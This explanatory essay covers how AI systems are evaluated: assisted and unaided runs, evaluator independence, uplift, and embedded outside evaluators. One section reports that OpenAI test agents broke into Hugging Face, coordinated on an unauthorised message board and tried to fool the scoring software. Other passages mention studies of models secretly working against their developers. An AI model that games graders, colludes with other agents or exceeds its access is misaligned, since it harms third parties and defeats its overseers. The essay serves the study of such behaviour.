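# Assisted and independent evaluation of AI systems, and who should check the evaluator

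## The parts of an AI evaluation

An AI evaluation tests whether a claim about an AI system is true. The claim may be about what the system can do, how it tends to behave, or whether its maker's precautions work. Usually, researchers give the system a series of questions or scenarios and analyse its responses, as NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* describes. The results guide repeated rounds of testing and fixing, which end in a decision on whether to release the system.

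Much of the confusion about such results comes from the word "independent", which can describe a system that works without human help, an assessor who does not answer to the system's developer, or two assessors who do not make the same mistakes. An evaluation can be independent in only one of these senses.

### One evaluation from start to finish

Suppose a company sells a coding agent, which is an AI model joined to software that lets it read files, edit them and run commands until a job is finished. The agent, Mender, repairs faults in other people's programs. The company has released five versions, Mender 1 to Mender 5, and made each by altering the one before. It now wants to say that Mender 5 is better than Mender 4. (Mender and all its figures are fictitious.)

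"Better" is too vague to test as it stands. *Best Practice* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a body of nine countries and the European Union, recommends that evaluators first decide why they are testing. They should then define exactly which ability they will measure and state what the definition leaves out. The company might define "better" to mean that Mender 5 produces a working repair more often than Mender 4 when given a written report of a fault in a business program and no further help. This definition leaves out a good deal, such as whether a human programmer could maintain the repaired code, and a high score will not support claims about anything left out.

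The next part is the system under test, meaning the model together with the tools, instructions and software around it. *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026), from Singapore's AI safety institute (Singapore AISI), compares the model to an engine and the system to the complete product. In *PLE*, Han, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents 85 professional engineering tasks and ran most of their fourteen models in seven different pieces of agent software. Changing the software moved a model's average score by 0.7 to 12.1 points out of 100, with a median of 3. So if the company tests Mender 4 in last year's software and Mender 5 in this year's, a gap of a few points may come entirely from the software. That hardly matters to a customer who buys the whole product, but it matters a lot to anyone who wants to know whether the model improved.

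The company then collects 200 fault reports from real projects. Each is a task, which Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* defines as a single test with set inputs and criteria for success. Each attempt at a task is a trial, and one trial is rarely enough, because the same system can succeed on one attempt and fail on the next. When Han and colleagues ran their strongest model three times on every task, its score on a single task varied by 15.4 points on average, while its average over the whole set stayed fairly steady. The company runs Mender three times on each task, for 600 trials in all.

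A harness gives the model its tasks, tools and memory and records what it does. Anthropic divides it into an agent harness and an evaluation harness. The agent harness lets the model act and is part of the product. The evaluation harness supplies the tasks, keeps the records and adds up the grades. Only the agent harness is part of the system under test. The evaluation harness has to start every trial from a clean copy of the project. In some internal tests, Anthropic found that its model Claude gained an unfair advantage by reading the change history left over from earlier trials.

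The record of a trial also has to separate what the agent wrote from what it achieved. In Anthropic's example, an agent may report that it has booked a flight when the database holds no reservation. Mender may likewise report a repair that does not work.

The grader checks this. Mender's main grader is a set of software tests. Tests that failed because of the fault should now pass, and those that passed before should still pass. An AI judge, a second AI model, grades the quality of the code against written criteria, and a programmer reads a sample. Anthropic describes the trade-offs between these methods. Software checks are cheap and repeatable but can fail a valid answer in an unexpected form. AI judges can grade open-ended work, but their verdicts vary and people have to calibrate them. Human experts are slow and expensive.

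Suppose Mender 4 succeeds in 61 per cent of its trials and Mender 5 in 68 per cent. Somebody still has to say what that means, and the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science expressly leaves the interpretation of results outside its guidance. There is plenty of room for choice here. Take an agent that succeeds three times in four on a certain kind of task, and let it try three times, with each attempt unaffected by the others:

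- the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.25³, or about 98 per cent;
- the chance of three successes is 0.75³, or about 42 per cent.

Both figures are correct. The first suits a programmer who will pick the best of three repairs, and the second suits a customer who needs the system to work every time. People interpreting the results also need a threshold. Singapore AISI suggests naming the failures that nobody will tolerate at any overall score and, where an absolute standard is hard to define, comparing the system with its earlier versions, with people or with similar products. If Mender 5 repairs more faults than Mender 4 but once deletes a customer's records, it does better in the comparison but still can't be released, because deleting records is an intolerable failure.

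Finally, an organization publishes the result. In *What information should AI evaluators share?*, ISED, Canada's industry department, asks for enough disclosure that readers can judge an evaluation's quality and limits and, where feasible, others can repeat it. The request is reasonable because a publisher can mislead readers without changing any scores. For example, the company could publish only the results for the programming languages in which Mender 5 did well.

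### Where the verdict can go wrong

Writers use "evaluator" for several of these parts. Singapore AISI reserves the word for people and calls the graders "evaluation techniques", though the same article later refers to "rule-based evaluators", which are software. It is more useful to define an evaluator broadly, as whatever turns a system's behaviour into a verdict, whether a person, a set of tests, an AI judge or an organisation. A fault in any of them can make the verdict wrong, and the final score will not show where the fault was.

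The error can be large. Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42 per cent on CORE-Bench, a set of tasks about reproducing published research. Anthropic reports that one of its researchers then found that the grader rejected "96.12" when the listed answer was "96.124991…", that some instructions were ambiguous, and that some tasks involved chance, so nobody could reproduce them exactly. After repairs, and with less restrictive agent software, the same model scored 95 per cent. Anthropic changed several things at once, so its account does not show how much each contributed. A developer also has more reason to look for mistakes that lower its score than for mistakes that raise it.

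Some mistakes make an AI system look better than it is. In the *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), a comparison of AI agents across several benchmarks, leaked data invalidated one agent's results on the TAU-bench benchmark, and the researchers discovered the leak only through an automated analysis of the logs. Sometimes the task's instructions don't match the grader's criteria. METR, a nonprofit that measures the length of tasks AI systems can complete, found that some of its tasks told agents to reach a certain score while the grader required them to exceed it, so models that followed the instruction scored lower than models that ignored it.

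### First, second and third parties

It also matters who runs the evaluation. The standard terms for this come from ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), which covers testing and certification of all kinds. In a first-party assessment, the provider of the thing being assessed does the work itself or hires an outside consultant and controls the work. A second party has a user's interest in the thing, as a buyer does. A third party is independent of the provider and has no user's interest in the thing.

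Writers on AI disagree about who counts as a second or third party. A joint framework from three campaigning groups, Accountable Tech, AI Now and EPIC, explains "second-party" as "contracted vendors". NTIA, a US government agency, quotes that framework. Longpre (2025), in *In-House Evaluation is Not Enough*, counts the UK AI Security Institute as a second party, along with the outside testers in OpenAI's red-teaming network, who probe its models for faults. His third parties include any user, journalist or researcher who reports a flaw. But Ahmad, describing OpenAI's own practice in Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations*, counts partnerships with AI safety institutes as third-party assessment. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) uses the loosest definition, counting anyone outside the team that designs, develops and deploys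 the system as a third party, which might include a colleague from another department.

| Who tests Mender | ISO/IEC | Common usage in AI |
|---|---|---|
| The company's own test team | First party | First party |
| A consultant whom the company pays and controls | First party | Second party |
| A bank that is thinking of buying Mender | Second party | Third party |
| A university laboratory with no ties to the company and no use for Mender | Third party | Third party |

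The AI usage suits Mender better, because the company decides who sees a new version before release. In this usage, the first party is the developer, a second party evaluates at the developer's invitation, and a third party is independent of the developer. The boundaries are not always clear. METR takes no payment from AI companies, but NPR notes that METR said in one report that free use of their products and access to unreleased models give it a reason to stay on good terms with them.

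A developer's own tests are still useful. NTIA's *Independent Evaluations* (2024) credits internal assessors with better access to the relevant material and, at the time, more mature methods. It also says self-assessment is unlikely to be enough, because firms may be more forgiving of themselves than outsiders would be and often keep the results private. Even the Frontier Model Forum, the large developers' own industry body, accepts that outside assessment can add expertise and independence of method. Longpre argues that internal testing leaves gaps in coverage, since no internal team speaks every language in which people use these systems. The Mender company probably knows better than anyone where its agent fails, but it also has the most to lose by disclosing those failures.

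### Three meanings of "independent"

When a report states that Mender 5 repaired a program "independently", that word describes the run as unaided, meaning that nobody helped the system after setting the task. In an assisted run, people give hints, fix the system's mistakes, choose among its attempts or redirect it.

ISO/IEC defines independence as freedom from the control or authority of another person or organisation. The practical tests of an AI evaluator's organisational independence are whether its pay, access, staffing and right to publish depend on the developer. The standard defines impartiality separately, as objectivity about the outcome, so a developer's employee may be impartial and an outside evaluator may be biased.

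Error independence means that two evaluators do not tend to make the same mistakes on the same cases. Suppose two judges each give the wrong verdict on one repair in ten. If their errors are unrelated, both will be wrong on about one repair in a hundred (0.1 × 0.1), and their agreement is good evidence. If they always err on the same repairs, both will be wrong on one in ten, and the second judge's verdict adds no evidence.

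An evaluation can have one of these three kinds of independence and lack the other two. Mender 5 receives a fault report and works alone for forty minutes, so the run is unaided. The company's staff chose the task, ran the test and published the score, so organisational independence is missing. The two AI judges are built on the same model as Mender, and they approve a repair that only hides the error message, so error independence is missing too. The company could still truthfully announce that Mender "completed the task independently and two judges confirmed it".

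Published work can be mixed in the same way. The agents that Han and colleagues tested worked unaided and saw no grades or feedback. But the researchers work for Google, and three of the fourteen models were Google's, though the best of them came fourth, so there is no obvious sign of favouritism. Claude Opus 5.5 was the AI judge for the 44 tasks that engineers had written from start to finish, and it also had the highest score on the whole benchmark.

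The researchers checked the effect of this by grading the work again with Google's Gemini 4 Argon as judge. With both models running in the same agent software, Gemini's score on those 44 tasks rose by 3.6 points and Claude's by 1.3. The difference of 2.3 points combines any bias each judge has towards its own work, and the comparison cannot separate the two. It is small compared with the 50-point spread between the best and worst models, but not compared with the gaps between the top models. The two judges also agreed on 95.5 per cent of individual verdicts on Claude's work, but this does not establish that their errors are independent, because judges can agree on a wrong answer. Establishing that would require testing both judges on cases with known answers.

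### Lineage, promotion and status

Mender 1 to Mender 5 form a lineage, a series of systems in which each version was made by changing an earlier one. Promotion is the decision to replace the current version in a lineage with a new one. The company promotes Mender 5 when it withdraws Mender 4 and gives customers the new version.

Status is a recognised standing that permits something, such as release, reliance or a public claim. A bank that lets Mender repair its payment software without checking the repairs has given it a status. Promotion requires only a comparison between versions, and Mender 5 could beat Mender 4 even if both were unfit for payment software. A status also does not automatically carry over to later versions. If the bank approved Mender 3, it relied on tests of a system that has since changed twice.

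Mender's score of 68 per cent therefore leaves three questions open. The first is how help affects a result. If an engineer had pointed Mender 5 to the right file in thirty of the tasks, whose ability would the score measure? The second is who checks the evaluator, since the company's staff and its AI judge produced the score together. The third is what would give people outside the company good reason, after five releases, to call the lineage "improved", "safe to release" or "able to do research unaided".

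## When people help the system being tested

If an engineer points Mender 5 to the right file in thirty of its tasks, the score of 68 per cent measures the engineer and the agent working together. Nobody can tell from the score how much the engineer contributed. Without the help, Mender might have found each file a minute later, or it might have made none of the thirty repairs.

Help that comes before the run doesn't make the run assisted, but it can change the score just as much, so readers need to know about it too. (Help for the evaluator, such as a developer's advice on how to run the test, is a separate matter.)

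### Where help comes in

People usually first help a system by giving it the problem. Posing a good research question requires judging that it matters and that an answer is within reach, which is a large part of research. King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, observes that people generally give a predictive model its problem, its data and its measure of success, and he does not count prediction alone as scientific autonomy. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave AI agents the central questions of two unpublished papers. The researchers who wrote those papers stated the questions without hinting at promising approaches. But each question had already led to a paper, so the agents started with questions known to be fruitful.

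The people who set a task can also help the system by breaking the task into manageable steps. In SciCode, experts split 65 scientific programming problems into 288 parts. *How Is Automated Research Evaluated?* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) points out that the benchmark therefore tests whether a system can carry out a plan, but not whether it could have made one.

People also build the harness, the software around the model during a test. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published by the ARC Prize Foundation in September 2026, reports two scores for the model on a benchmark of interactive puzzles. Astra scored 62.7 per cent in the foundation's standard harness and 99.9 per cent in one that used OpenAI's own features for managing what stays in the model's context. The model was the same, so the 37-point difference came from the harness. Both scores are valid, but they have different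 uses. The higher one is relevant to people who will use Astra with those features, and the foundation treats the lower one as the fair comparison with other companies' models.

People can give a system hints with the task or during the run. In one SciCode setting, the system also receives the scientific background to each problem. Zhang and colleagues report that this raised the share of complete problems that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, solved from 4.6 to 12.3 per cent, or from three problems to eight.

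When a run gets stuck, someone may restart a crashed program, correct a command or tell the agent to continue. In PostTrainBench, for example, agents train small language models within a time limit. According to a leaderboard note quoted in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, people prompted GPT-5.5 to continue each time it stopped early. Such a prompt contains no information about the task, but it gets the agent to use time it would otherwise have left unused.

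People can raise a system's score without interacting with it, by choosing the best of several outputs. On MLE-bench, a set of 75 machine-learning competitions adapted for AI agents, OpenAI's 2024 model o1-preview reached a medal standard in 16.9 per cent of single attempts. When it had eight attempts at each competition and needed only one to succeed, it reached that standard in 34.1 per cent of competitions. If every attempt had had the same independent chance of success, the figure would have been about 77 per cent (1 − 0.831⁸). Evidently the model kept failing in many competitions, and the extra attempts helped mainly in those where it sometimes succeeded.

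A best-of-eight score also assumes that someone can tell which attempt succeeded. MLE-bench has a hidden-test grader to do this. A researcher with eight draft papers and no answer key has to use their own judgement, which is a form of help to the system. Selection can also go unreported. Kirgis and colleagues warn that a developer can submit many machine-written papers to conferences and announce only the acceptances.

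Finally, people may help write up the result. The company Intology reported that its system Zochi had a paper accepted at ACL 2025, a leading conference on language research. People helped prepare the manuscript, review it internally and reply to the referees. Referees judge the submitted paper, so a person's clear explanation may lead them to accept work that the system could not have explained by itself.

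### Keeping a log of interventions

An evaluator can make most of this visible by logging each intervention. The log should include the time, exactly what the person said or changed, the state of the run just before, and whether the system had asked for help.

The record should also show who made the decisions. In *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science*, Zheng, Pan and Lan (2026) distinguish whoever carries out an activity from whoever has authority over what happens next. An agent might propose ten hypotheses and run every experiment while a person chooses which hypothesis to pursue, and a log of typed commands could miss that choice. They also warn that human approval can be a formality if the person cannot inspect the evidence or overrule the system, so an entry that reads "approved by a human" may mean a great deal of help or none.

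Interventions vary in importance. One way to rank them is by how much of the answer they contain:

| Rank | Kind of help | Example with Mender |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Logistics | Renewing an expired password |
| 2 | A push to go on | Typing "continue", or allowing another hour |
| 3 | General advice | Asking for a clearer explanation of the repair |
| 4 | Information about this task | Naming the file that contains the fault |
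| 5 | Part of the work | Rewriting the faulty line, or choosing the best of three repairs |

Kirgis and colleagues kept such a record in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They ran Claude Opus 4.8 on their two research questions and gave each agent about six days, $3,000 of model use, additional computing power for experiments and web access. Their log lists three interventions. The researchers worked around a harness fault that kept crashing the session, extended the run by 24 hours after the agents submitted drafts that their own AI reviewer rated "Weak Reject", and asked for a rewrite because the first versions were inscrutable. On the scale above, these interventions rank 1, 2 and 3, and none contained anything about the research questions.

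The agents failed anyway. The researchers who wrote the original papers graded the results as conference reviewers would, and gave them 2 and 1 on a scale from 1 to 6. They objected to badly chosen data, conclusions that went far beyond the experiments, and dense writing. The agents had dropped their more ambitious ideas after small, weak tests and then spent days defending negative findings. Their AI reviewers pointed out many of the same faults, and the agents responded by adding caveats. The agents did much better at engineering, running hundreds of experiments and repairing many technical faults. The paper's summary says all of this engineering was done "without human help", which is slightly overstated, since the researchers running the test had to patch the harness themselves.

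The help makes this failure more informative. An agent that fails with an extra day and a second chance at the writing would presumably have failed without them. If it had failed unaided, that could have meant only that it ran out of time.

However, the study covers only two papers and five runs, including two pilots. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the questions in their own way. Some of the core team disclose that they are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is imminent. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra five weeks after the study appeared, so the result may already be out of date for the strongest systems.

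The ranks in the table are only a rough guide to an intervention's effect. "Continue" has a low rank, but it decides the outcome if the agent would otherwise have stopped halfway. A better test is to save a copy of the run just before the intervention, then continue from that point several times with the help and several times without it. If Mender succeeds in nine of ten continuations when the engineer names the file, but in only two of ten when she doesn't, the hint accounts for most of the successes. If Mender succeeds nine times either way, the hint only saved it some time.

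### Success alone, success together, and uplift

There are three quantities to keep apart:

- Unaided success is the share of tasks that the system completes alone.
- Joint success is the share that people complete with the system.
- Uplift is joint success minus the share that comparable people complete without the system.

None of them can stand in for another. To see this, imagine three firms that try Mender on their own faults.

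| Firm | Mender alone | Programmers alone | Programmers with Mender | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ash | 60% | 80% | 85% | 5 points |
| Birch | 60% | 20% | 65% | 45 points |
| Cedar | 10% | 40% | 85% | 45 points |

Mender alone does equally well at Ash and Birch, but Birch gets nine times the uplift because its programmers repair so few faults by themselves. Ash and Cedar have the same joint success, although Mender alone is six times as successful at Ash. Birch and Cedar have the same uplift but very different unaided results. Uplift can also be negative, for example if programmers accept bad repairs from Mender that they would have noticed in their own work.

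To measure uplift, researchers need a comparison group, preferably one assigned at random, because people who choose to use a system may already be better at the job. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial, run from June to August 2025, in which 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks that together model making a virus from its genetic material. One group could use language models and the other had only the internet. In the language-model group, 5.2 per cent (about four people) completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6 per cent (about five) in the internet group. The language-model group did better on four of the five separate tasks, with the largest gap in growing cells (68.8 against 55.3 per cent), but none of the differences was statistically significant.

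The trial found no clear uplift, but it was too small to rule out a moderate one, and it did not cover any model from 2026. Language models were already doing well on written biology tests at the time, so anyone using those unaided scores to predict what novices could do in a laboratory would probably have expected a larger effect.

Anthropic has tested Claude on the same job with and without human help. In Project Fetch, teams of Anthropic employees, randomly assigned to work with or without Claude, programmed a robot dog to fetch a beach ball. Claude Opus 4.7 later attempted the job alone in three trials. Anthropic had to leave out the steps that needed a hand-held controller, and it did not time a person fetching the ball with the control program that Claude wrote. The unaided test therefore covers only part of the job, and a fair comparison has to exclude the missing steps from the teams'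 results.

Uplift also changes as people learn to use a system. The post *A breakdown of AI capability levels focused on AI R&D labor acceleration* grades AI systems by how much they speed up research labour, and it counts the speedup only after people have had a reasonable time, perhaps six months, to fit the system into their work. A trial held in the first week could easily find less uplift.

Uplift can matter a great deal even when a system can't work alone. In the table, Cedar's programmers more than double their success with an agent that nearly always fails alone. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* criticises a risk report by Anthropic for overlooking the possibility that AI could speed up AI research substantially before automating it fully. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* accepts that public benchmarks can't show how much AI is speeding up AI development,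 and that the evidence has to come from inside the companies.

### What a record of assisted work can show

Often the only evidence of how well a system works unaided is a record of ordinary assisted work. Suppose an agent attempts 100 tasks and succeeds at 60, 27 without help and 33 after at least one human intervention. The record alone establishes only that the unaided success rate would have been between 27 per cent (if none of the 33 would have succeeded without help) and 60 per cent (if all of them would have).

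The upper limit holds only if no intervention turned a success into a failure. If people sometimes sent the agent in the wrong direction, it might have completed some of the 40 failed tasks by itself, and the true figure could be above 60 per cent.

The success rate on tasks in which nobody intervened is a poor estimate of unaided success on the whole set, because people tend to leave a run alone when it is going well. Suppose people intervened in 60 of the 100 tasks, and 27 of the other 40 succeeded, which is 67.5 per cent. To estimate unaided success on the whole set, the evaluator has to repeat the 60 helped tasks without help. If 11 of those succeed, the estimate is 38 per cent, give or take the usual variation between runs.

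OpenAI has published a figure of this kind. In OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), which appeared on 6 September, the company announced that by its own measurements it now had an "automated research intern". By this it means a system that does clearly specified research work while people direct it, and some of that work would occupy a skilled researcher for a few days. It also reports that over the last six months more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range, measured by the time a person would need, involved one or more interventions. (The 60 successes in the example are invented, but 33 out of 60 is likewise a little over half.)

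The interventions are consistent with OpenAI's claim, because its definition includes human direction, but they limit what the claim can mean. Tasks of four to eight hours take a working day at most, while the definition extends to tasks of a few days. OpenAI says that agents need more steering as tasks become more complex, so the share of successes that needed help is probably higher on those longer tasks. Whether the system should be called a "research intern" remains open, but the figure doesn't support the idea that it can do a researcher's work unaided.

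OpenAI's method leaves some doubt about the figures too. An AI classifier judged whether each task had succeeded, and the analysis excluded tasks whose outcome was uncertain. If most of those were failures, the success rates are too high. One intervention is enough to put a task in the helped group, so a single "continue" counts the same as a day of corrections. A breakdown by the importance of the interventions would be much more useful.

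### Measuring the division of labour

Anthropic instead measures how the company and its model divide the work. In *AI is now building AI*, Raj describes the company's R&D Automation Index, which uses a scale from the research organisation Epoch AI. The scale runs from AL0, with no AI involvement, to AL5, where AI works with no human in the loop. At AL3, AI does large parts of the work under close direction. At AL4, it does most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises.

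In August 2026 Anthropic placed 26 per cent of its AI research and development at AL4, up from less than 1 per cent in February. More than 90 per cent, including that 26 per cent, was at AL3 or above, and nothing had reached AL5. Readers could miss the overlap in Ghaffary's Bloomberg report, *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, which says that Claude leads 26 per cent and "also collaborates" on about 90 per cent.

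All of this work is joint, because a person supervises even at AL4. The index measures how much of the work Claude does. A high level does not prove that the work succeeded or that people would have done less without Claude. In principle, a company could move tasks from AL3 to AL4 just by supervising them less closely.

The ratings are also hard to check. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Anthropic built the index from internal records, including Slack messages. Its own models made the ratings, estimating how much of the work models from the same family had done. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges the risk of using AI to evaluate AI-generated work and the lack of standard methods. Surveying the staff instead would not solve the problem, because calibrated answers to this type of survey are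 hard to get, according to METR's earlier research.

Similar labels on other scales can mean something else. *AutoResearch AI* (2026), a survey of automated science, uses levels L0 to L4. At L4, routine research no longer needs people. At L3, a system coordinates much of a project and produces credible results without a person routinely checking each step. A system that runs every stage from idea to finished paper is still at L2 if people have to decide whether its results are valid. Work that Anthropic rates AL4 could therefore be L2 or L3, depending on how much the supervisor checks.

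### Which claims each kind of run supports

The main argument for assisted runs is that they resemble real use, in which programmers interrupt their agents and agents stop to ask questions. The website Ftrain quotes Anthropic on how much real use can differ from a test. METR had judged a model capable of tasks that take a person nearly five hours, while 99.9% of turns in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, ended within about 42 minutes. Anthropic warns against comparing these numbers directly. METR's figure is the time a person would need for the task, in a setting where nobody interacts with the model. The Claude Code figure is how long the agent ran before it stopped or somebody interrupted it.

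But what people let a system do in real use also depends on how much they trust it. Anthropic found that the longest stretches of work in Claude Code grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 in three months. The growth was smooth across new model releases, which the company took as a sign that existing models could do more alone than people let them. Records of assisted use can therefore understate what a system can do alone, as well as overstate it.

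Assisted runs can also show what a system might do with better tools. If Mender fails only because a password has expired, the failure is a poor guide to its ability to repair programs. The log is useful here because some kinds of help are much easier to automate than others. Restarting an agent that stops early is one of the easier kinds. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* describes repeating one of its two tasks with GPT-5.6 Sol, using software that restarted the agent with a fresh AI review whenever it stopped with time and money left. The agent used up its $3,000 in just over two days and again made no novel contribution, and the restarts did not supply the judgement about which experiments were worth running.

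The main reason to test a system unaided is that evaluators don't have to work out afterwards how much of its success was due to a helper. Other evaluators can also repeat the test without finding an equally skilled engineer, and some real uses are unaided, such as an agent that works overnight. However, a trivial obstacle can end an unaided run, so a low score may reflect the test's setting more than the system's ability.

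To claim that Mender repairs faults overnight with nobody on duty, the company needs unaided runs and must count every attempt. To claim that Mender makes its customers' programmers more productive, the company needs to compare similar programmers with and without the agent, and Mender's unaided score is no substitute. A claim that Mender cannot do some dangerous thing is more convincing if skilled people tried to help it and it still failed. If the claim is about what people could do with Mender's help, the evaluator should test people like those who might misuse it, as Hong and colleagues did with novices. The company may also say that Mender would succeed alone with better tools. An assisted run can make that plausible, but it remains a forecast until somebody builds the tools and repeats the run without the engineer.

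## When the developer helps the evaluator

Outside evaluators often need help from the company whose system they are checking. Suppose a university laboratory wants to know whether Mender 5 ever deletes a customer's records. If Mender deletes records once in 50,000 repairs, a laboratory that buys the product and runs 500 repairs has only a 1 per cent chance of seeing it happen. The company has logs of two million repairs, which at that rate would contain about forty deletions. The laboratory therefore needs the logs, and probably an engineer to explain them. But the company decides which logs to hand over, which engineer to send and, if it insists on a contract, what the laboratory may publish.

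The main trade-off in outside evaluation is between independence and access. Evaluators can publish anything if they keep away from the developer, but then they see little more than a customer does. Working inside the company lets them see far more, though only what the company permits.

Evaluators can't answer some questions without inside access. TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI accoglie sei valutatori di Apollo Research* gives an example from John Steidley of Palisade Research. A model may do well on a test of whether it lets people shut it down, but only someone who has seen the training data can tell whether the developer trained it to pass that test. Until recently, developers also usually called in outsiders shortly before a release, too late to see what a model did during training or inside the company.

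### The review after the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI asked two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to study the agents' behaviour, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board they had set up without permission. About 700 joined the attack. Many had tasks that no agent could complete by the permitted method, and they apparently wanted to learn how the test's scoring software worked so that they could fool it.

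The three researchers spent six days on site. They had about 1,300 transcripts, each a record of what one agent did and how it reasoned, and most were extremely long. Even if all three had worked all six days, each would have had to read about 72 transcripts a day. So they gave most of the reading to AI agents, which often made mistakes. These AI readers ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, the same OpenAI model that about 5 per cent of the attackers had run on.

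### What the developer controls

OpenAI chose the reviewers, as developers generally do. Wijk and colleagues admit that METR's wish to stay on good terms with AI companies can affect its work, even if a developer doesn't pick a friendly evaluator. They also knew they might discourage other developers from inviting outside reviewers. Both considerations affected their judgement in drafting, editing and redaction, though they stand by their main conclusions.

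As usual, METR took no payment, but it estimates that its free use of OpenAI's models was worth about $400,000. This free access did not fund salaries, but the researchers could not have analysed so much data in the time without AI. They also needed OpenAI to raise their usage limit from 40 million to 400 million tokens (short pieces of text) a minute and to turn off safety filters that were blocking their work. A less cooperative developer could have severely hampered the review without openly refusing anything.

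A shareholding would be worse than a fee, because the evaluator would lose money whenever its findings hurt the company. Anthropic says its evaluators must not hold a stake in it or depend on it financially or operationally, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*. A possible takeover creates a similar problem. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) relays a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire, one of its new evaluators, for more than $5 billion. Goodfire reportedly declined.

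The developer also controls what evaluators see and how long they have to see it. OpenAI first offered Wijk and colleagues two days, then invited them back twice to deal with gaps in their data. On the first two visits they had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. They took "PHASEONE", a word in the agents' messages, for a phase of a joint project, and learned only on the third visit that it was the name of an agent, one of the main organisers. Without the later invitations, they might well have published this mistake. They never got to question the model behind about 95 per cent of the attackers, because OpenAI had deactivated it. OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't use it either.

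The parties also limited the review to seven agreed questions. OpenAI added one of them, which asked whether the test itself had contributed to the agents' misbehaviour. It was a fair question, and the answer was largely yes. But the agreement left out how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how far the security breach had spread, and whether the company's own investigation and planned repairs were any good. The review therefore covers the agents' conduct in much more detail than the company's.

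Interviews help evaluators find out what they have failed to ask for. Wijk and colleagues spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers, partly to understand how the company had compiled the data. METR has since proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Privacy matters because employees may be reluctant to contradict their employer if it can find out what they said.

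Finally, the developer may control publication. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the review, except a general account of its scope and terms. The private version contained more than 100 verbatim excerpts from the agents' reasoning. OpenAI limited the public version to 30, so the researchers paraphrased others. They also made corrections and edited for structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's comments. In a comment on the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior*, one reader blamed OpenAI for demanding such restrictive terms and then taking credit for an independent investigation. The reader wanted outside investigators to have the same access and editorial freedom as the US board that investigates air crashes.

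This control over publication was not unusual. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, developers shared their most capable internal models and private information about how they used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each developer, and the developers approved which non-public information could go into the public report.

### From pledges to agreements

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to advance its models more slowly. The first step of his plan was to bring in embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a developer's offices and systems. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged to do the same, with "employee-like access".

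Later that month, both companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* describes a voluntary agreement that covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI's own summary, in which the company says it agreed to "independent assessments of our safety controls". This is a much weaker promise than Altman's, because a company could keep it by showing an auditor a small, well-chosen part of its work. Mowshowitz points out that when OpenAI announced its evaluators, it cited the accord but not Altman's pledge.

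Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had admitted six METR staff. On 16 November, OpenAI named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Apollo will examine whether models could secretly work against their developer and whether OpenAI would notice. Transluce, a nonprofit research laboratory, will review the tests that OpenAI uses to detect deception, manipulation and similar behaviour.

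Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the best account of any of the November agreements, setting out the terms point by point. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* gives many of the terms of Apollo's agreement. The main source on METR's work at Anthropic is Anthropic's announcement, which Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) quotes.

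| | Hugging Face review | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People and time | Three people, six days | Six people, from October | Six people, four months | Staff whom OpenAI approves, six weeks |
| Scope | Seven questions about 18 days in June and July | Risks, incidents and company practices | Four agreed claims about models that subvert controls | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests |
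| Material | Transcripts and the agents' main message board | Roughly what Anthropic's risk staff see, minus customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture | Relevant code, data, training results and model versions | A handful of models, selected tests and many past transcripts |
| Talks with staff | Nine researchers | Staff may share information as they would with a colleague | Staff whom OpenAI selects, though Apollo can suggest names | Staff whom OpenAI approves, according to Mother Jones |
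| Publication | OpenAI can remove non-public information | No veto, but Anthropic can require redactions in narrow categories fixed in advance | OpenAI can ask for redactions, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable | OpenAI can ask for redactions, and Transluce can publish no results on internal-only models |

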